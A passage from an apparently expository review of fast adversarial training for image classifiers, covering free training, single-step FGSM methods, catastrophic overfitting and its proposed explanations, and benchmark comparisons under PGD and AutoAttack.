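Gradient masking was a particular concern for free training because each replay in Free-m takes one full-sized FGSM step. Earlier networks trained on FGSM had resisted single-step attacks but not PGD.

Shafahi and colleagues first gave the attack more steps, which helps if gradients are weak but still point roughly the right way. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.63 points for Free-8 and 0.55 points for the PGD-7 network. On ImageNet at ε = 2, the accuracy of Free-4 was 43.4% with either 50 or 100 steps.

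More steps do not help an attack that is stuck in a poor region near its starting point, so *Adversarial Training for Free!* also used random restarts. Ten restarts lowered Free-8's accuracy under PGD-20 from 46.82% to 46.33%. The drop would usually be larger if the loss surface were rough and had many places where an attack could get stuck.

They then changed the loss that the attack tries to increase, since the usual one, cross-entropy, can fail against an overconfident network. The Carlini-Wagner loss instead compares the score of the right class with the highest score among the wrong ones:

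$$L_{\text{CW}} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$$

Here $z_y$ is the network's score for the true class and $z_i$ its score for another class. The loss is positive exactly when the network gets the image wrong. A 100-step attack with this loss left Free-8 at 46.60% accuracy and the PGD-7 network at 46.52%, so extreme confidence was not protecting either network.

Besides the numerical checks, the paper plots the loss around two test images as their pixels are moved along two directions at once, one adversarial and one random. For both networks, the loss surface is smooth and changes most along the adversarial direction. If the gradients had been masked, the direction found by the attack would not have stood out. Two images are a small sample, but the plots are consistent with the accuracy figures.

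PGD-trained networks tend to have gradients that follow visible features, so a strong enough attack makes an image look like the class the network assigns to it. Shafahi and colleagues also found this behaviour in Free-8 when they ran a 50-step attack at ε = 30, nearly four times the perturbation limit used in training.

The researchers did not run a gradient-free attack. They cited earlier work showing that such attacks do worse than PGD against adversarially trained networks and do better only when a defence masks its gradients. The reason to run one anyway is that if it had beaten PGD, it would have revealed masking.

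### The AutoAttack re-test

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on the free-trained and PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks. They also published results for the individual attacks in AutoAttack and for ordinary PGD with different step sizes. In the table below, the PGD attacks with a fixed step size used 100 steps and five restarts. The attacks that adjust their own step size also used 100 steps, but the cross-entropy version ran once and the targeted version ran once for each wrong class.

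| Attack at ε = 8 | Free-trained network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, steps of 16 levels | 48.83% | 46.46% |
| PGD, steps of 2 levels | 45.60% | 44.83% |
| PGD, steps of 0.8 levels | 44.45% | 44.93% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy loss | 43.66% | 44.75% |
| Self-adjusting PGD, aimed at each wrong class | 41.64% | 44.28% |
| Search for the smallest change | 43.44% | 44.75% |
| Square Attack, without gradients | 51.95% | 53.10% |
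| AutoAttack (all four methods combined) | 41.47% | 44.04% |

Square Attack was the weakest attack on both networks, as expected if their gradients are useful to an attacker. By contrast, against a network that did hide its gradients because its output changes in sudden jumps, Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.44%, while none of the gradient-based attacks in AutoAttack got it below 32%. The re-test was therefore consistent with the original conclusion that free training does not work by masking gradients.

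The claim of equal robustness did not hold up. It depended partly on the size of the attack's steps. With steps of 2 levels, the free-trained network was 0.77 points ahead of the PGD-trained one, but with steps of 0.8 levels it was 0.48 points behind. Of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8, the free-trained network was the only one whose accuracy fell by more than a few hundredths of a point with the finer steps.

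Free training may explain this sensitivity. With a step of 16 levels and a budget of 8, every pixel jumps to one of its two limits. Free-m trains on almost the same kind of perturbation, and the free-trained network did best against it. The network did worse when the attack could use values in between, which PGD training covers more thoroughly. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but Croce and Hein did not test it.

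The attack aimed at each wrong class caused the largest drop in accuracy. An attack that only moves away from the right class may head toward a wrong class that it can't reach within the perturbation limit. The targeted version tries all nine wrong classes and succeeds if any attempt works. It reduced the free-trained network's accuracy to 41.64%, compared with 44.56% under a non-targeted version with the same loss function and five restarts. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell less between the two versions, from 46.03% to 44.28%. The 2019 checks used more steps, more restarts and a second loss function, but none targeted the wrong classes one by one.

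The published figure of 46.19% may not be directly comparable. Croce and Hein (2020) warn in *AutoAttack*, the notes that accompany their code, that a reported accuracy may come from part of the test set or from a different network trained with the same defence. The network they tested had a clean accuracy of 86.11%, while Free-8 in the 2019 paper had 85.96%, so the two may come from different training runs. Ordinary PGD with steps of 2 levels gave 45.60% on the network they tested, close to the published figure, which suggests that the stronger attacks caused most of the drop.

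The free-trained network kept about 90% of its reported robustness, and the PGD-trained one kept 94%. RobustBench, which also records the results of stronger attacks when researchers find them, still listed the same two scores in April 2026. Among its 99 entries, the free-trained network ranked 83rd and the PGD-trained one 79th.

Croce and Hein did not test free-trained networks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The two CIFAR-100 networks they tested, both from other groups, scored 5.1 and 9.2 points below their reported accuracy. Free-8's three-point lead over PGD-7 on CIFAR-100 could therefore shrink or grow under AutoAttack.

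### Robustness on ImageNet

Earlier attempts on ImageNet had produced little robustness or needed large clusters. Shafahi and colleagues recount that one group trained against targeted FGSM, but a targeted attack with several steps broke the network completely. Another group trained with ten-step targeted PGD on 53 GPUs and reached 3.1% accuracy under a targeted attack at ε = 16. Xie and colleagues reached 35.8% with their 101-layer network, also against targeted attacks.

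Non-targeted attacks are harder to resist on ImageNet, where an attack succeeds if the model mistakes one breed of dog for another, so researchers test against them with smaller budgets. Shafahi and colleagues used budgets from 2 to 7, so their accuracies can't be ranked against that of Xie and colleagues.

At ε = 2, PGD-100 left an ordinary 50-layer ResNet with 0.04% accuracy. The free-trained versions did much better.

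| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0% | 0.04% |
| Free-2 | 71.2% | 36.3% |
| Free-4 | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Free-6 | 60.6% | 41.9% |
| Free-8 | 58.1% | 40.0% |

The headline number is 40% in the abstract, 43% in the main text, and 36% on the University of Maryland project page. All three are within the range in the table, but they correspond to different balances between clean and robust accuracy.

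Earlier researchers had broken three other defences with a budget of only ε = 2, reducing their accuracy to below 1%. Free training was a real advance over those, although its 43% accuracy was measured against PGD and is not guaranteed against other attacks. According to Shafahi and colleagues, the first provably robust method on ImageNet guaranteed only about 12% accuracy for changes of roughly comparable size.

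"Adversarial Training for Free!" includes no PGD-trained network at ε = 2, so its results don't show whether free training matched PGD at that budget. At ε = 4, it compares free training with PGD-2, which used steps of 2 levels and otherwise identical settings. PGD-2 did better on both measures.

| Network and training at ε = 4 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
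| 50 layers, Free-4 | 60.2% | 31.8% | 50 hours |
| 50 layers, PGD-2 | 64.1% | 36.3% | 174 hours |
| 101 layers, Free-4 | 63.3% | 34.3% | About 85 hours |
| 152 layers, Free-4 | 64.4% | 36.0% | About 121 hours |

On ImageNet, PGD-2 training reaches 36.3% accuracy under attack, compared with 31.8% for free training, and its clean accuracy is four points higher. Shafahi and colleagues describe this advantage as slight, but it means that about one-seventh more images withstand the attack. PGD-2 is also a weak form of PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it was nearly six points less robust than PGD-7, so a stronger attack during training might have widened the gap on ImageNet too.

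They compensated by using free training on a larger network with 152 layers, which came within half a point of the 50-layer PGD-2 network's robust accuracy and slightly exceeded its clean accuracy. The larger network reduces the saving in training time from a factor of 3.5 to about 1.4, and it needs more computation every time someone uses it. PGD-2 would probably also benefit from the extra layers, so the result shows how accurate a network can be after a given amount of training time, not that the two methods are equally good.

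Of the values they tried, m = 4 gave the highest robust accuracy at every budget from 2 to 7. Robustness at the larger budgets was hard to achieve, as it had been in earlier work with PGD.

### The loss of clean accuracy

Both free and PGD adversarial training make networks less accurate on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 95.01% with standard training, 87.25% with PGD-7, and 85.96% with Free-8, which nearly tripled the error rate from 5% to 14%. Most of this loss comes from adversarial training in general, since Free-8 was 1.3 points less accurate than PGD-7.

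The drop was larger on the harder datasets. Free-8 lost 16.7 points on CIFAR-100, though PGD-7 lost 19.0. On ImageNet, Free-4 lost 11.6 points at ε = 2. At ε = 4, it lost 15.8 points, while PGD-2 lost 11.9.

Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction $p$ of CIFAR-10 images come from a white-box attacker using PGD-20 at ε = 8 and the rest are unaltered, the ordinary network classifies $95.01(1-p)$ percent of all images correctly, and the Free-8 network $85.96(1-p) + 46.82p$ percent. The ordinary network gets more images right overall when $p$ is below about 0.16. The same calculation for ImageNet at ε = 2, with Free-4 and PGD-100, gives a threshold of about 0.21. A user may still prefer the robust network at lower attack rates if a mistake caused by an attacker does more harm than an accidental one.

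Raising m in free training trades clean accuracy for robustness without lengthening the training run, whereas each extra step in PGD training adds time. On CIFAR-10, Free-2 keeps 91.45% clean accuracy and still resists PGD-20 on a third of the images. But on ImageNet at ε = 2, raising m beyond 4 reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

### Where the claim holds

The conditions on computation hold wherever they can be checked directly from the paper, and the ImageNet timings are consistent with them. Whether free training matches PGD training in robustness depends on the dataset, the budget and the attack. The differences below compare Free-8 with PGD-7 on the CIFAR datasets, and a 50-layer Free-4 network with a PGD-2 network on ImageNet.

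| Dataset and budget | Time compared with ordinary training | Robust accuracy compared with PGD training | Clean accuracy compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 0.6% longer | 1.0 point higher under PGD-20, 2.6 points lower under AutoAttack | 9.1 points lower |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8% shorter | 3.1 points higher under PGD-20 | 16.7 points lower |
| ImageNet, ε = 2 | Not measured | Not measured | 11.6 points lower |
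| ImageNet, ε = 4 | Not measured | 4.5 points lower under PGD-100 | 15.8 points lower |

Free training removed nearly all the extra computation of adversarial training, but something else got worse on every dataset and at every budget. Models still lost clean accuracy, and at ε = 4 on ImageNet they were also somewhat less robust than a longer run could have made them.

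## Single-step training and its sudden failures

Free-m repeats each minibatch because Shafahi and colleagues wanted a multi-step attack. In *Fast is better than free*, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter argued in 2020 that one step could be enough. Researchers had largely given up training on FGSM because PGD attacks defeated the resulting networks, but free training also uses FGSM steps and produces networks that resist PGD. Wong and colleagues attributed the difference to the initial perturbation, which is zero in FGSM and carried over from the previous minibatch in Free-m. They suspected that the carried-over perturbation helps mainly because it is not zero.

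### One step from a random start

They tested this by giving FGSM training different starting points. In the version they recommend, each pixel of the perturbation starts at a random value within the budget, and the attack then takes one step of size $\alpha$:

$$\delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon, \epsilon) \qquad\qquad \delta = \Pi\Big(\delta_0 + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\big)\Big)$$

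A second forward and backward pass, on $x + \delta$, updates the weights. The method does not replay minibatches, so each weight update takes twice as much computation as in ordinary or free training.

Wong and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and averaged three runs of each version. They measured robust accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Start of the perturbation | Step size (levels) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
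|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch | 8 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each run took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Starting the attack from the previous minibatch's perturbation worked slightly worse than starting from random noise, which supports the paper's argument that the old perturbation contains little useful information about the new images. But the test used FGSM training, so it does not show how much the replays add to free training.

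Wong and colleagues' best FGSM result is close to the published 46.33% for Free-8 and 45.80% for PGD-7, but those figures were measured on a different network with weaker attacks. They also trained their own network with all three methods, using the same techniques to speed up each. PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, 4.6 points more than FGSM. Free-8 reached 46.18% in 21 minutes, about the same robustness as FGSM, but its clean accuracy was 78.38%, more than five points below FGSM's.

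Readers in 2020 had reason to suspect gradient masking, so Wong and colleagues also ran an exact check on small MNIST networks. They used integer programming to find the share of test images that no perturbation within the budget could make the network misclassify. With a budget of one tenth of the range from black to white, that share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Exact checks are too slow for larger networks, so the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results rely on attacks alone.

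In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues had already combined a random start with a half-sized step in a method called R+FGSM, which first shifts every pixel up or down by half the budget. Wong and colleagues ran it ten times on MNIST. Its robust accuracy averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed. Drawing the shifts evenly from the whole range the budget allows raised the average to 72.92%, and also taking a full step raised it to 86.21%, with a standard deviation below one point. Taking a full step with the original start lowered the average from 34.58% to 26.53%.

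### Separating the algorithm from the engineering

*Fast is better than free* reports training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in 6 minutes, compared with 10 hours for free training. Most of that difference comes from Wong and colleagues' use of a smaller network and two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training, rather than from how each method builds its attack. One technique was a cyclic learning rate, which rises from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero within a single short run. The other was mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers.

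They then gave all three methods these advantages and looked for the shortest run of each that reached 45% robust accuracy. The last column of this table is the number of epochs multiplied by the number of passes per epoch.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes | Backward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 104.9 | 17.5 | 80 |
| Free-8 | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 80 |
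| FGSM, random start | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 | 30 |

Wong and colleagues count each replay as an epoch, so the 80 epochs of free training are ten visits to each image with eight replays per visit. Free-8 and PGD-7 needed the same number of passes and the same time, even though Free-8 made eight times as many weight updates in those passes. The researchers attribute this to free training benefiting less from the cyclic learning rate.

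On the same hardware, the original recipes took 674 minutes for free training and 4,966 minutes for PGD-7. The smaller network and the fast techniques therefore made free training 39 times faster and PGD-7 284 times faster. Switching from Free-8 to FGSM cut training time by a further factor of 2.8. The sevenfold saving that Shafahi and colleagues measured depended on long training runs, and at this target it disappeared once both methods used a short schedule.

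On ImageNet, free training still had higher clean accuracy. Both methods used a 50-layer ResNet, and robust accuracy was again measured against PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| Training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | ε = 2 | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| Free-4 | ε = 2 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| FGSM, random start | ε = 4 | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
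| Free-4 | ε = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

The times exaggerate the difference between the algorithms because only FGSM ran in mixed precision. With mixed precision, free training took 38.8 hours, 3.2 times as long as FGSM instead of 4.3 times. The FGSM runs also started on smaller images, which take less computation. When Wong and colleagues gave free training the same techniques and the same amount of computation at ε = 4, its robust accuracy fell to about 27%. They cautioned that they had tuned these techniques for FGSM and that free training might do better with other settings. With the longer run, free training still gives 3.5 to 5 points more clean accuracy than FGSM at about the same robustness.

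### Catastrophic overfitting

Starting from zero, or taking a step of 16 levels, left the CIFAR-10 network with no robustness to PGD. The network became reasonably robust at first, but then its accuracy under PGD dropped to zero within a couple of epochs, even on the training images, while it still resisted FGSM. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and thought it might explain why earlier researchers had failed with FGSM.

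Wong and colleagues explained the collapse by a lack of variety in the training attack. A step of 8 levels from zero puts every pixel exactly at the limit of the budget. A step of 16 does the same from any random start, because it can cross the whole range from −8 to +8. With a step of 8 from a random start, about half the pixels reach the limit and the rest end up in between. With a step of 10, about five-eighths reach it. When Wong and colleagues attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations tended to lie between zero and the limit, where the network had never trained.

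Variety in pixel values cannot be the whole explanation, because a few fixed values are sometimes enough. Starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation with a step of 8 gives only the values −8, 0 and +8, and it worked on CIFAR-10. R+FGSM also gives only zero and the two limits, but it often failed on MNIST. The datasets differ, so these results do not refute the idea that variety helps.

An easy safeguard is to run a short PGD attack on one training minibatch after each epoch and stop training when accuracy on it suddenly drops. With this early stopping, the zero-start run reached 38.86% robust accuracy and the run with the 16-level step reached 40.38%. Both had clean accuracy of about 71%, roughly 15 points lower than in the completed runs.

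### How a network can resist one step and lose to several

A network can defeat a one-step attack by bending the loss surface so that the slope at the starting point leads somewhere harmless.

Suppose that every pixel moves $t$ levels in the direction that FGSM chooses at the original image, and that the network's margin, which is positive when its answer is right, follows the curve

$$q(t) = 1 - t + \frac{t^2}{8}$$

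At $t = 0$ the margin is 1 and falling, so FGSM takes its full step to $t = 8$, where the margin is 1 again and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 2 levels reaches a margin of −0.5 at $t = 2$ and −1 at $t = 4$. The network is wrong everywhere between about 1.2 and 6.8 levels, but training from a zero start tests it only at 8.

A random start can expose the dip. From $t = -4$, a step of 8 levels lands at $t = 4$, where the margin is lowest, and the next weight update acts to raise the margin there. A step of 16 levels from the same point passes over the dip and ends at the limit.

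Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, varied the size of the FGSM step on a collapsed network and found that a weaker attack did more damage. Accuracy was high with a step of 6 levels but dropped sharply with a step of 2. They call this epsilon overfitting because the network has learned to resist particular step sizes rather than the whole range of permitted changes.

Short PGD attacks can also miss the collapse. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked one-step training as it failed and found that accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

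### Straighter gradients and stronger noise

Random starts turned out to be only a partial remedy. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, found that both random-start FGSM and free training are prone to catastrophic overfitting, and that stopping early leaves a worse network than a sound training run would. They aimed to make the one-step attack reliable by keeping the gradient's direction nearly constant within the budget. Their method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

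$$\lambda \Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, so the penalty is zero where the slope is constant. On the curve above, the slopes at $t = 0$ and $t = 8$ are opposite, so their cosine is −1 and the penalty is as large as possible. Reducing the penalty requires computing how a gradient changes with the weights. This means backpropagating through the backpropagation itself, which makes training considerably slower.

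De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, avoided that extra computation with a method called N-FGSM. Random-start FGSM treats the noise as part of the attack and clips the sum of noise and step to the budget, while N-FGSM treats the noise as a change to the training data. It may draw noise from a range wider than the budget, then adds an FGSM step to the noisy image without clipping the result. If the noise reaches 16 levels and the step is 8, a pixel can move by up to 24 levels during training, although the test only allows changes of up to 8. The final perturbations therefore vary in size, and many go well beyond the budget that other methods stay within.

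*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) compares these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet at ε = 8, then tests a new loss function on them.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 75.99% | 41.38% | 0.30 |
| FGSM, random start | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 45.75% | 3.02 |
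| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |

GradAlign took longer than PGD-10 and was 2.6 points less robust, even though one-step training is meant to save time. N-FGSM came within 0.6 points of GradAlign in a fifth of the time. Small differences in training time mean little, because N-FGSM and random-start FGSM both take two passes per update. You and Lee kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images, so a collapse late in training would not show in these figures.

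Free training has been stable at ε = 8. All five of Shafahi and colleagues' Free-8 runs stayed robust. Pan cites results from the FastAT Benchmark, a 2026 comparison of fast methods, in which free training's AutoAttack accuracy varied by only 0.17 points between runs, compared with 5.33 points for random-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's warning that free training can collapse therefore probably matters most in harder settings, such as larger perturbation budgets.

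One-step methods fail more often at larger perturbation budgets. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16. Random-start FGSM collapsed in all three runs, and so did GradAlign, although its designers had reported that it prevents the problem. The choice of $\lambda$, the weight on GradAlign's penalty, may partly explain its failure, since a penalty strong enough at one budget may be too weak at another.

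### Rival explanations of the collapse

A curved loss surface explains how the network resists FGSM, but not why training makes the surface curve. Studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the cause in the training examples, the features the network learns, and how its weights change during training.

Lin's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, focuses on what Lin calls abnormal adversarial examples. These are perturbed images on which the network has a lower loss than on the originals, even though the attack was meant to raise it. Lin trained a network with random-start FGSM at ε = 16, and its robustness collapsed in the ninth epoch. Within that epoch, the number of abnormal examples was closely tied to the loss of robustness.

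Lin proposes that the collapse comes from a feedback loop. A slight distortion of the decision boundary produces a few abnormal examples. Training on them increases the distortion, which produces more of them. This would explain why the collapse is so fast, and why a collapsed network often classifies altered images more accurately than unaltered ones. Zhao and colleagues report a collapsed CIFAR-100 network that classified 47.41% of FGSM-altered images correctly but only 39.40% of unaltered ones. Lin found that suppressing the abnormal examples prevented the collapse. In later work in the thesis, Lin describes the collapsed network as relying on "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let it resist the training attack without becoming robust. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights of each layer during training.

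Zhao and colleagues compare such shortcuts to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a particular trigger in its input. They propose that FGSM's perturbation becomes the trigger. Once the network can recognize the perturbation, it can infer the right answer from it without relying on features that survive an attack.

Zhao and colleagues compared the perturbations computed for different classes of image. In a healthy network after five epochs, each class had distinct perturbations. In a collapsed network after 20 epochs, the distributions for the classes overlapped completely. They interpret this overlap as a sign that a separate pathway in the network was dominating the gradient. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their theory, because a trigger that reveals the right answer must differ between classes. They argue that the class-specific part is present but weak.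 To test this, they kept a running average of the perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss that pushed new perturbations away from that average. The collapse stopped, as expected if the network had been relying on a class-specific pattern.

They also found that collapsed networks contain weights that are unusually large compared with their layer's average. The table gives results at ε = 16 at the end of training, including results for a remedy that penalizes these weights.

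| Training at ε = 16 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 80.80% | 0.00% |
| GradAlign | 70.86% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, pushed away from class averages | 73.34% | 14.76% |
| FGSM, with one epoch on unaltered images after a collapse | 73.79% | 15.11% |
| FGSM, with a penalty on outlying weights | 74.84% | 15.70% |

Training for one epoch on unaltered images restored the network's ability to learn from the attack, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the collapse tends to return. All three runs with the penalty on outlying weights stayed stable, which is good evidence that large weights are involved in the collapse. It is weaker evidence for the backdoor analogy, since the penalty could help for other reasons. NuAT, an older method that smooths the network's outputs around each image, did better in the same comparison, with 18.06%.

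The analogy also predicts that the weight penalty should help outside adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues used images poisoned with faint patterns for each class, which a network learns in training and then fails on ordinary pictures. With patterns of up to 4 levels, the penalty raised accuracy on ordinary pictures from 17.50% to 86.71%. With patterns of up to 8 levels, accuracy reached only 46.57%, so the analogy holds better for weak patterns than for strong ones.

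To study the weights directly, Pan trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches, one with the current weights and the other with a running average of recent weights. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

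Pan then tested the network at points along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. Training corrects the weights only when the loss changes, so it does little to reverse a movement that hardly affects the loss. This is a good explanation for why a collapsed network does not recover by itself.

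Pan's theory explains less well why the network leaves its robust state. It treats the movement as random drift, which should cancel out in the running average. But resetting the weights to that average did not fix plain FGSM training, which ended at 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, because the drift has a steady direction that eventually pulls the average along. Lin's feedback loop or the trigger that Zhao and colleagues describe could cause this steady drift, so the three explanations may cover different parts of the same process.

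Pan and Zhao's group disagree about where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the outlying weights form most of the harmful pathway. Pan took the groups of weights that had changed most and reset them to their values from before the collapse. Robust accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% in the healthy network, which suggests that the damage spreads through features that the whole network uses. The two tests used different budgets and started FGSM differently, and a group of weights can contain both outliers and ordinary values, so neither result rules out the other.

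Resetting to the average worked better on a method that Pan designed to keep the average robust. The method adds terms to the loss that keep the network's outputs for attacked and unaltered images close together. Without resets, half the runs collapsed. Pan then reset the weights whenever robust accuracy on held-out images fell more than 8 points below its best value. None of the four runs collapsed, and their mean AutoAttack accuracy was 50.45%. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by one epoch, and the network finished at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan notes that four successes out of four are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%.

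### Matching the step to the curve

Teymourian and colleagues developed a method called SORA that changes the size of the attack's step during training. If a fixed step can jump over a dip in the margin, the remedy is to estimate where the loss peaks and stop there. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the attack and $p$ its sign. Near the starting point, a step of size $\alpha$ changes the loss by approximately

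$$\alpha \lVert g \rVert_1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, p^{\top} H p$$

where $\lVert g \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes. If the surface bends downward, the loss is highest where the two terms balance. $H$ is far too large to compute for an image, but the gradient $g'$ at a point $\alpha_0$ further along shows how much the slope has changed. Substituting it gives the best step:

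$$\alpha^{*} = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v} \qquad\qquad v = \frac{p^{\top} g'}{\lVert g \rVert_1}$$

On a straight slope, $v$ is 1 and the formula gives the largest step allowed. On the earlier curve, with the loss taken as the negative of the margin, the slope is 1 at the start and 0.5 after 2 levels. So $v$ is 0.5 and the best step is 4 levels, which is where the network is most wrong.

Like free training, SORA gets the second gradient from the backward pass that updates the weights, which takes almost no extra computation. Teymourian and colleagues average $v$ over recent batches to set the step for the next one, so the estimate is always slightly out of date, like the perturbation in Free-m. They set $\alpha_0$ to about 5 levels and the maximum to twice the budget. SORA then picks a random step between zero and $\alpha^*$ for each pixel, which adds variety.

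Comparing the directions of the same two gradients also gives a warning. In one FGSM run, their alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but requires extra computation.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step for almost the whole run, so there was little curvature to adapt to. SORA helped far more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures. The table also includes ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. All networks are 18-layer ResNets, with ε = 8.

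| Training | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| Lin's suppression of abnormal examples | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

N-FGSM and Lin's method had prevented the collapse on standard benchmarks, but they kept almost no robustness on PathMNIST. For this comparison, Teymourian and colleagues ran each rival method with the best settings from earlier work, without tuning them for the new data. When they searched separately for better settings, they found none that worked on PathMNIST for some methods. For others, the settings that worked there did much worse on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

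They also removed parts of SORA one at a time on PathMNIST. Removing the random choice of step for each pixel lowered accuracy under PGD-10 only from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the estimate of the best step lowered it to 17.23%. Random variation had been enough for Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10, but it contributed almost nothing here once the step followed the curvature.

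## What robustness costs once training is fast

Published training times for fast methods are hard to compare because each method uses its own network, schedule and settings. Pan and Yao (2026) removed most of these differences in *FastAT Benchmark* by rewriting more than 20 methods in one codebase and training each for 100 epochs with the same batch size and learning-rate schedule. They used 18-layer ResNets and only the standard training sets, and ran every method three times. The table gives average results for CIFAR-10 and for Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

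| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, seconds | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 75.20% | 44.34% | 1,979 | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 1,941 | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 2,605 | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 6,954 | 51.37% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
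| PGD, averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49% | 7,027 | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

Free training is no longer a good choice by these measures, because N-FGSM, the one-step method with extra noise, takes slightly less time and is more accurate on both datasets, with and without an attack. On CIFAR-10, LIET's robust accuracy is 5.6 points higher than free training's, and it takes about ten minutes longer to train. PGD with averaged weights gains another half point but takes another 74 minutes.

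The averaged PGD run is the fair comparison because the fast methods in the benchmark also use weight averaging. This technique keeps a second copy of the network and, after each update, sets its weights to 99.95% of their previous values plus 0.05% of the current network's weights. The copy therefore mostly reflects the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10. Compared with the PGD run without averaging, free training seems to give the same robustness in less than a third of the time, much as Shafahi and colleagues reported in 2019. When both use averaging, free training is about six points behind PGD on each dataset.

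LIET, a one-step method from 2025, is designed to prevent catastrophic overfitting by removing information about the correct label during training. This fits the account of Zhao and colleagues, in which a collapsed network classifies images using label information in the perturbation. Pan, Yao and two colleagues designed LIET and tested it against rival methods that they had reimplemented themselves. Its lead over PGD on Tiny-ImageNet is also smaller than the variation between runs. There is stronger evidence that LIET comes close to PGD's robustness in about 40% of the training time.

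On CIFAR-10, LIET reached 55.97% accuracy under PGD-50, compared with 54.17% for averaged PGD training, but averaged PGD training did better under AutoAttack. SSAT, another one-step method, fell from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

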